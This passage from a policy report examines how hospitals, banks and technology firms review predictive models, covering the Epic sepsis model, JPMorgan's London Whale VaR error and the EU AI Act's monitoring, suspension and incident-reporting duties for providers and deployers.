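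In the silent phase, doctors don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't change the outcomes that the team uses to judge them. In normal use, an alert might warn that a patient is about to develop a dangerous infection, and the doctor might give antibiotics at once. If the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm, although it may have saved the patient's life.

Each checkpoint requires documents. For one fast-track review, Duke Health (2024) lists a training plan, screenshots, a fact sheet with instructions for users, and a record of any change to the model's inputs, thresholds or intended decisions. Reviewers may also require a protocol approved by the research ethics board before clinical use. Oversight continues for as long as the model is in use, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

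The programme can keep a tool out of the hospital. Its director, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, says in Duke University's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that if a tool creates more risk than benefit, "we do not move forward". It is harder to establish how often that happens. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that the programme was managing 52 models, but that figure measures the committee's workload, not how many models the reviewers refused, changed or withdrew.

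### Thirteen decisions in Wisconsin

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how a central committee at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, appoints a subcommittee for each application. The subcommittee tests the model on the hospital's own patients before use and continues to meet afterwards. The paper reports that, across nine applications, these committees had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy.

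None of the models was retired because reviewers had caught it failing. One predicted unusually busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the department grew busier, managers began to schedule more doctors every day and no longer needed the prediction. The one model that was never deployed is the only clear case of reviewers stopping a model because it performed poorly.

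A single rejection is hard to interpret, like a low override rate, because the models that reached the committee may have been good, or the committee may have missed faults in those it did not reject. Liao and colleagues also report that the hospital replaced some models with better versions, which they offer as evidence that monitoring works. Somebody must have compared the versions, although a hospital can also switch because a new product has become available. The account comes from people who work within the system they describe, and they acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI that a supplier has built into a larger product without advertising it as an algorithm.

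### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of a hospital model involved a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals had bought. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

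Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

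Other hospitals obtained very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent tests of this first version, from slightly worse than guessing to good. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. Epic had also checked the model against outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not discover either problem from its own patients.

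Michigan's hospital had a clinical AI committee that acted on a different fault in the same model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that COVID-19 changed the hospital's patient population and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model began to raise spurious alerts, and the committee switched it off in April 2020. This is a rare published example of a review body detecting drift and stopping a model in use. The hospital evidently resumed using the model later, since Wong and colleagues report that it was producing alerts there again before the new version replaced it.

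Epic released that second version in 2022. It lets each hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at Michigan and three other health systems, on about 227,000 hospital visits, and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same visits, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site and on every measure.

The model still needs careful handling. About 41 of every 1,000 Michigan visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of these, the model would flag roughly 190 visits, including 25 with sepsis, and miss the other 16 sepsis cases. The analysis also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before staff had a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed,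 the model caught about 42% of all cases.

The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients, or raise many more alerts, than it expected. This is strong evidence for testing each model locally, even after the supplier has improved it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that researchers have published few evaluations of the new version.

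The product improved after outsiders measured its faults, but their findings may not have caused the improvement. Hospitals were slow to benefit. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some of those may have had acceptable results with it, and others may have lacked the staff to tune and test a replacement. A hospital that had never tested the old version would not know whether its results were acceptable.

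### How many hospitals test their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of American hospitals for the federal office in charge of health technology policy. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic records. The table shows how many of these had checked their models on their own data.

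| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Almost no hospital reported making no checks, but many respondents did not know whether any had been made. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anybody monitors the models, they have probably never received a warning from the monitoring staff.

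Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models rose between 2023 and 2024, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, reported 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 shares for "all or most" models, so comparing them with the 82% and 74% of hospitals that had tested at least a few models in 2024 would exaggerate the progress.

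Only 41% of independent hospitals (those without a parent organisation) had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, against 76% of hospitals in larger systems. For bias, the figures were 31% and 62%. Independent hospitals also use predictive AI much less often, but when they do, their patients are less likely to be protected by a local test.

About three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a committee for predictive AI. Chang and colleagues compare this sharing of accountability to the three lines model in finance. The comparison is loose because the survey did not cover whether the groups checked each other's work or which of them could stop a model.

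These figures probably overstate somewhat how much testing hospitals do. Hospitals described their own conduct, and only 51% responded, though Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to compensate for differences between hospitals that did and did not reply. More importantly, the survey covered whether hospitals had tested their models, but not what they found or did next. Published advice has a similar gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review by Khan and colleagues of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, which found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

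### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's model review group noticed defects in a new risk model before approving it. In 2012, traders in the London branch of the bank's chief investment office were making huge bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The press called one trader the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

The bank limited such bets partly through value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan's VaR was the loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20. If the VaR rose above a set limit, the office was supposed to reduce its risk.

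In January 2012 the investment office breached its own VaR limit and the bank-wide limit. According to the Senate investigators' account, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the bank hurriedly adopted a different one late that month. It did so without the approval it should have obtained from its regulator, the OCC. The new model immediately cut the office's VaR by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk.

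According to the January 2013 report of JPMorgan's management task force, the internal reviewers knew that staff calculated the VaR by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and noted that this was prone to error. They also had little evidence of how the model would have performed on past losses. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the investment office would automate the calculation. The task force found that the office had pressed for a quick decision and that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws.

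The spreadsheets contained a mistake that the review had missed. The model's developer meant to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 / 105, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would produce 10 / 210, or about 4.8%. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

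JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012 and went back to the old one. By then the trades were losing money, and the losses eventually reached $6.2 billion. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the task force blamed operational errors in the model for masking the losses.

The Senate inquiry, which lasted nine months and covered nearly 90,000 documents according to Compliance Week, blamed much more than a spreadsheet. It found that managers, risk staff and traders received routine reports of breached limits, but the bank mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Traders, risk staff and analysts often criticised the risk measures and proposed changes that would make the portfolio look safer. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the Senate report also accused the bank of trying to hide the losses and faulted the OCC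 for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades.

Of the three conditions for effective challenge, influence was the most clearly missing. The reviewers were competent enough to see that the process was unsafe, though a more thorough test might have exposed the formula. The investment office had poor incentives, because it gained from a lower VaR, and it supplied much of the evidence. But the decisive weakness was that the model could go into use with known defects. US bank regulators had advised against this in April 2011, nine months earlier. A review group with influence would have kept the old model running until the office had automated the new one.

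The case is famous because the losses were enormous, so it is not evidence of how often model review fails. A correct VaR might not have prevented the losses, because the office disregarded many other warnings. But the case does show that reviewers can find and record a defect in a model without affecting whether people use it.

### Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

Technology companies seldom publish what their internal reviewers find, so researchers mostly rely on interviews. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said their organisations began responsible AI work only after outside pressure, gave nobody clear responsibility for the results, and rewarded other goals.

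For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Interviewees struggled to have their concerns taken seriously when a product launch was approaching. Companies rewarded measurable progress, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that staff relied on to make changes. A review function should make raising problems routine, but in these companies it depended on individuals being willing to put their careers at some risk.

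More recent studies describe better-organised work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, developers often found biases by chance or tested for them because one colleague cared about the subject. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Studies published after 2023 more often report specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and records of failures that users have reported. In some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

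In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This evidence is more convincing than interviews with a different group each year would be, but it concerns attitudes, and a developer who takes ethics more seriously may still have no power to delay a launch.

The people who build models do not always engage with formal procedures. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an attempt to improve the templates, checklists and audits of one technology organisation. Between April and November 2023, the researchers observed three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a data scientist and a member of the governance team. They concluded that better forms would not solve the main problem, which was that many practitioners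 felt little connection to the process or resisted it. As the title suggests, a developer could decide that the rules did not apply to their own model.

Deng and colleagues find that companies in regulated fields such as finance and recruitment often formally require fairness tests but rarely assign people with the skills to do them. They also find that documentation can have no clear owner, fall out of date when developers change a model quickly, or be written only to show compliance. JPMorgan similarly had a review process and a written list of improvements but used the defective model anyway.

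Interviews can show why a process fails but are weak at measuring how often it does. People who agree to talk may be unusually committed or unusually frustrated, and they usually cannot show researchers a confidential model that they failed to stop. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Everyone who wrote the review also wrote some of the studies it covers, and most of them work or have worked with large technology companies' researchers, so they know the field well but are also assessing their own work.

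### What an effective review function needs

Access to outcome data has the strongest support. Researchers at several hospitals could measure the Epic model's faults because they had its scores and the patients' records. They found large differences between sites, which the supplier's figures did not show. But even good records can mislead. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their count left out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. The benefits agency has the same problem with families who never appeal.

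Some evidence suggests that an independent reporting line helps. At JPMorgan, the office that wanted the new model was able to hurry its reviewers, and the interviews describe product launches taking priority over the work of ethics staff. Reviewers whose careers do not depend on a launch should find it easier to reject a model. Still, nobody has compared otherwise similar review teams with different reporting lines, and UW Health's committee rejected a model even though it reports to the existing clinical and informatics leadership. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that found well-defined, emerging and "interpersonal" forms of governance, depending on each centre's resources. A centre that could not afford reviewers would gain little from an independent reporting line.

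Michigan's committee switched off a model that was already in use, while JPMorgan's review group approved one that it knew to be unsafe in practice. Two cases from such different organisations are weak evidence that reviewers need the power to suspend a model, but the reasoning is strong, because a reviewer who can only advise has to persuade someone who may benefit from the model. Suspension also has to be practical. Wong and colleagues, for example, could not run both sepsis models silently because the hospitals depended on them for care.

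There is least evidence for setting a deadline for answering findings. JPMorgan's investment office used the new model before it had automated the spreadsheets, and many hospitals kept the first Epic model for years after researchers had published its faults. A deadline might have helped in both cases, but no study has tested one. It could also do harm if managers met it by replying quickly instead of fixing the model. The benefits agency's automatic pause should therefore last until the review team has confirmed that the model is fixed.

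These conditions may also depend on each other. A team without the power to suspend models can document the same fault every month, even with good outcome data, and a team that has the power may suspend the wrong model if it lacks that data. Surveys cannot separate the effects, because the hospitals that test their models most thoroughly also tend to be larger and belong to bigger systems. A hospital system could learn more by introducing the power to suspend and a deadline in randomly chosen hospitals first, and in the others a year later. An independent team would need to look for faults in the same way in both groups, because a hospital that stopped looking would appear to have improved if the system counted only the faults hospitals reported. The team would also need to count the days until someone repaired or withdrew each failing model.

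## Does the AI Act require a review function?

The hospitals and banks described so far set up their review teams by choice or under their sector's rules. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems in the EU, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers will have to do most of the work of a review function, from testing a system to investigating its failures, and deployers will have to do a smaller part. None of these duties mentions a review function, and the Act doesn't require a separate team for this work, so the dispute is about whether an organisation can do it properly without one.

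### What providers must do

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a "continuous iterative process" with regular reviews throughout the AI system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after release. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The supplier of the benefits system would therefore have to address a screen that hides conflicting income records, but not the agency's decision to cut its caseworkers from 100 to 25.

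The provider must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. It therefore can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results, but it still chooses which error rates to measure. Suppose it decides that the benefits system may wrongly recommend refusal in at most 4% of cases. The system passes because its overall rate is 3.3%, even though the rate is 9% for 2,000 of the 40,000 applicants. If the provider had set the same limit for each group of applicants, the system would have failed. Since the thresholds must suit the system's purpose, a regulator could object that an overall rate isn't enough for a system that decides on aid.

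Under Article 17(1)(d), the provider's quality management system must include procedures for examining, testing and validating the AI system before, during and after development. The provider must specify how often it will carry them out, but the text published by the AI Act Service Desk sets no minimum frequency. This duty resembles model validation in banks, but it lacks the effective challenge that bank regulators wanted, because the people who built a model may also validate it.

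Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, from the Act's preamble, gives the purpose as learning from experience and correcting faults in time.

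This is the closest the Act comes to a bank's ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. However, the supplier depends on the agency for the most useful data. The supplier may be able to count overrides, but only the agency can re-decide a sample of refusals. Article 72 mentions deployers only as a possible source of data, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". A supplier that wants reliable figures should write the exchange of data into its contract.

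Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health, but also breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

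- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A developer who corrected a discriminatory fault before the provider reported it could break this rule, so the provider needs somebody who knows the procedure before an incident happens. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system and a way to make providers, and to some extent users, clearly accountable.

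Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules in each member state. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes this for many systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of these systems report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. If the benefits system were one of them, its supplier would report to the AI Office, while the agency would still report to the national authority.

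The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet certain elements of the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option that the original Act reserved for microenterprises. The benefits supplier does not need an outside body to approve its arrangements before the system goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment.

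### What deployers must do

Deployers don't need a quality management system, but Article 26(1) requires them to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. How much review work the agency has to do may therefore depend on its supplier's instructions. If they require deployers to decide 500 files again every month, the agency has to organise that work. If they only recommend "regular checks", the agency can decide much of what that involves. A supplier may prefer vague instructions because demanding ones could put off customers.

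Under Article 26(5), the agency must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. According to the European Commission's text of the article, if the agency has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the agency.

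The review team's finding of 180 wrong recommendations could well trigger the duty to suspend, because unjustified refusals of aid may violate the rights to equal treatment and social assistance. If so, the week that the agency allows for a serious finding to reach the director could be too long. Withdrawing the system only for applicants with irregular earnings makes practical sense, but it might not be enough, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend "the use of that system". An authority might accept a partial suspension as proportionate, and the agency would be wise to ask.

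Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of logs would cover about 1,000 applicants with irregular earnings and 90 wrong recommendations, enough to reveal the pattern. But a family whose appeal takes nine months could win after the agency had deleted the record of what the system recommended. The agency therefore has good reason to keep logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

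Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must describe before first use how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm and the human oversight measures. They must also describe what they will do if a risk materialises, "including the arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something in it changes. The amendment reduces the paperwork by letting them refer to a data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it.

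The reference to internal governance is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployer to have an accountability programme. The reference is weak, because an agency might try to comply by writing that the director will consider any problems. A private employer that screens job applicants with a high-risk tool doesn't have to make the assessment at all, unless it provides public services.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 contributes least to a review function, although it is the only one of these duties that clearly applies already. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the chapter that the legislators postponed, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems don't apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the amended literacy duty an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. The agency must consider its staff's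 experience and the people on whom they use the system. The duty also covers the analysts who check the system, so the agency could not train only its caseworkers.

### The argument that these duties need a review function

EU lawyers interpret a rule by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's report on the code of practice for general-purpose AI uses these methods, along with the principle of *effet utile*, under which courts prefer readings that give a rule practical effect. The same methods apply to the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

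The best argument for a review function is the purpose of Article 26(5). The article would protect few people if an agency could monitor a system by asking caseworkers to mention anything odd, because each caseworker sees too few applicants with irregular earnings to notice the pattern. The agency might therefore never have "reason to consider" that the system endangers this group's rights, and the duty to suspend would never arise. The incident deadlines have a similar weakness. They run from the day somebody becomes aware of an incident, so an organisation that never looked for incidents would rarely miss a deadline.

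A court that wanted these duties to work could therefore conclude that monitoring must be able to detect patterns across many decisions. A large agency would then need someone with access to all the files, the skill to analyse them and the time to do it regularly.

The argument is easier to make for providers because the wording also supports it. A process that is continuous, systematic and lasts for the system's whole lifetime is a standing activity. A provider that disbanded its testing team after launch and waited for complaints would not meet Article 72's requirement to collect data actively.

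### The argument that the Act prescribes tasks

Those who disagree can point out that the Act requires systems, procedures and plans, but no team. EU legislators have written clearer rules when they wanted a separate function. The GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to instruct the officer on how to do the job. The Capital Requirements Directive, an EU banking law, requires banks to have a risk management function that is independent of their operations. Even the voluntary code for general-purpose AI makes assurance a separate responsibility. Articles 17 and 26 of the AI Act contain nothing similar, which looks deliberate.

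This argument is stronger for deployers because Article 17 binds only providers and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Suppose a recruitment firm with six employees uses a high-risk tool to screen 200 applicants a year. Its manager could read all the rejected applications every quarter and would probably learn more than a statistician could from so few cases. Requiring the firm to hire separate analysts would be disproportionate.

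The 2026 amendment also gives organisations more freedom. It removed the Commission's power to impose a template for post-market monitoring plans, and the legislators said one benefit was that providers could tailor monitoring to their organisation. A court would therefore have difficulty finding in the Act an implied duty to create a particular kind of team.

The second argument is more persuasive about separation, but it doesn't show that an organisation can do without review capacity. A provider must have people who keep testing and monitoring its system, even if they also develop it. The benefits agency must be able to find patterns in 40,000 decisions a year. It could employ analysts, share them with another agency, buy the analysis from an outside firm or release experienced caseworkers for a few days each month. If nobody does this analysis, the agency will struggle to argue that it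 monitors the system.

AESIA's advice on separate testing teams and a joint governance structure goes further than this minimum. A Spanish company that followed these non-binding guides would have a good answer for an AESIA inspector, but another country's authority could expect something different. AESIA presents separation as advice, which is weak evidence that the Act does not require it, since the agency would have good reason to say so if separation were a legal duty.

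### How banks can use financial law

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the postponement. Banks also have some lasting relief, because the Act lets them meet some of its duties by following EU internal governance rules that already apply to them.

| Duty | What a bank may do | What the bank must still do |
|---|---|---|
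| Quality management (Article 17) | Meet most of the duty by following financial law's governance rules | Follow the Act on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and take harmonised standards into account |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Combine it with risk procedures that EU law already requires | Cover everything in Article 9 |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Build it into existing plans for systems in the Annex III category that includes credit scoring | Achieve an equivalent level of protection |
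| Incident reporting by providers (Article 73) | Report fewer kinds of incident if other EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties | Report breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights |
| Monitoring by deployers (Article 26(5)) | Meet the duty by following financial law's governance rules | Suspend risky systems and report incidents |
| Logs (Article 26(6)) | Keep them with the records that financial law requires | Preserve the logs |

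The entry on suspension depends on how one reads Article 26(5). The duties to monitor, suspend and report are in the same subparagraph, but the exception for banks covers only "the monitoring obligation". A bank that found discrimination in its credit model would therefore be unwise to keep using it on the ground that the bank had followed its governance rules.

Financial law also has a different emphasis, because its governance rules aim largely to keep banks solvent. Validators might therefore approve a model that predicts total defaults accurately but refuses women more often than equally reliable men. Article 27 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring banks to carry out an impact assessment before they use a high-risk system to score people's credit.

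A bank that takes the exception and relies on financial law may face a stricter rule about separating those who check work from those who do it than a company that cannot take the exception. The bank has to maintain an independent risk function, whereas a software company that follows Article 17 can let its developers check their own work.

### Standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards could give providers more detail about how to organise this work. EN 18286, on quality management, is further along than prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies opened a draft of EN 18286 to public comment in October 2025. The requirements in prEN 18229-1 may change because it is still a draft.

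Providers can follow a standard as soon as the standards bodies publish it, but they gain a presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that adopts EN 18286 before its citation still has to show that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. After the citation, an authority that doubted the provider's compliance would have to overcome the presumption. Providers may also choose another method, as long as they can show that it meets the Act's requirements.

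Neither standard would answer the question for the benefits agency. EN 18286 concerns a duty that deployers do not have, and prEN 18229-1 deals mainly with what a system must allow people to see and do. The Commission's guidelines could help more, because under the 2026 amendment they must now also cover deployers' duties under Article 26. However, the amendment sets no date for that part of the guidelines.

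The Commission has made more progress on several related documents:

- It published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026.
- It published draft guidance and a template for incident reports on 26 September 2025, almost two months after its legal deadline, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) shows.
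- It has asked for comments on a questionnaire for impact assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.
- Its guidance on post-market monitoring plans is due only three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

A supplier that waited for the last of these would have little time to design a plan, agree on data with its customers and test the arrangement. It would do better to start from the text of Article 72 and adjust the plan later.

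### Penalties

Under the version of Article 99 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to a provider that breaches Article 16, which includes the duties on risk management and quality management. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small supplier with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined at most €1.2 million for either breach. Any organisation that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the lower figure again applies to smaller firms.

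Articles 4 and 27 are not on the list of breaches that carry the €15 million limit. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so an agency that skips its impact assessment may still face a national penalty. For the systems it supervises, however, the AI Office can impose fines at the €15 million or 3% level for a breach of any applicable provision. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists an inspection or fails to carry out a correction.

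The benefits agency might not have to pay a fine, because each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. In a country that exempts them, pressure would have to come from official orders, complaints and court cases. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority. An applicant who believes a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can also ask the agency to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's part in it.

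A review function can raise or lower a fine. When authorities set the amount, they consider the organisation's technical and organisational measures, whether it reported the infringement itself and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A company whose analysts find a fault and whose managers report it promptly can expect some credit. If the managers do nothing about the analysts' report, it becomes evidence that they knew about the fault.

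### What would settle the dispute

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A suitable case might arise if a company challenged a fine for inadequate monitoring. The national court could then ask the CJEU whether Article 26(5) requires a deployer to analyse results across many decisions. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled slightly more than two years after the German court's referral. Since the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027, an answer before 2030 seems unlikely.

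Guidelines on Article 26 could come earlier and would influence national authorities even without binding them. To be useful, they would have to address whether a deployer that makes tens of thousands of decisions a year can meet its duty if nobody compares error rates between groups. They could also suggest a size below which a manager's periodic check is enough.

National legislators may be able to act without waiting for either. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so public authorities in member states may examine a system more rigorously before they use it. Providers' duties, by contrast, are fully harmonised. If this is right, a country might be able to require review teams in its benefits agencies but could not impose the same duty on their suppliers. However, the argument concerns scrutiny before deployment, and a permanent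 team would go further.

### What a review function contributes to each duty

An organisation that already has a review function can use the function's work as evidence of compliance. The table shows which duties each product of that work helps to meet. In most cases the organisation also has to act on the findings.

| Product of the review function | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
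| Inventory of AI systems | Record-keeping (Article 17(1)(k)) | For public authorities, checking and registering systems (Article 26(8)) |
| Validation report | Testing against thresholds set in advance (Article 9(8)) and validation procedures (Article 17(1)(d)) | Description of specific risks in the impact assessment (Article 27(1)(d)) |
| Monthly performance report | Post-market monitoring (Articles 17(1)(h) and 72) | Monitoring (Article 26(5)) |
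| Error rates for each group of applicants | Evaluation of risks that emerge after release (Article 9(2)(c)) | Updates to the impact assessment (Article 27(2)) |
| Sample of files decided again | Evidence that the system still meets the Act's requirements (Article 72(2)) | Evidence for deciding whether to suspend the system (Article 26(5)) |
| Analysis of overrides | Improvement of the oversight measures (Article 14) | Support for competent overseers (Article 26(2)) |
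| Report of a serious finding | Incident report, investigation and correction (Article 73) | Warning to the provider and authorities (Article 26(5)) |
| Archive of logs | Record-keeping (Article 17(1)(k)) | Storage for at least six months (Article 26(6)) |
| Training examples based on real errors | Information and training for deployers (Article 9(5)(c)) | AI literacy (Article 4) |

The monthly performance report cannot replace an overseer with the power to stop the system, because the harm may be done before anyone writes the report. Suppose the supplier installs an update on 2 May, just after the April report, and the system starts to treat one-off payments as monthly income. The next report comes out in early June, after about 3,300 more applications have gone through. A caseworker who notices three strange refusals on the first morning can override them and ask the duty supervisor to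 stop the system before other families receive refusal letters.

The agency would also break the law if it relied on the report alone, because Article 26(2) requires it to assign human oversight to competent people in addition to monitoring the system. It also needs a faster way to report incidents. If the caseworker suspects that a wrongful refusal contributed to an applicant's death, the supplier's ten-day limit for reporting the incident may already be running, and the agency can't wait until June to tell the supplier.
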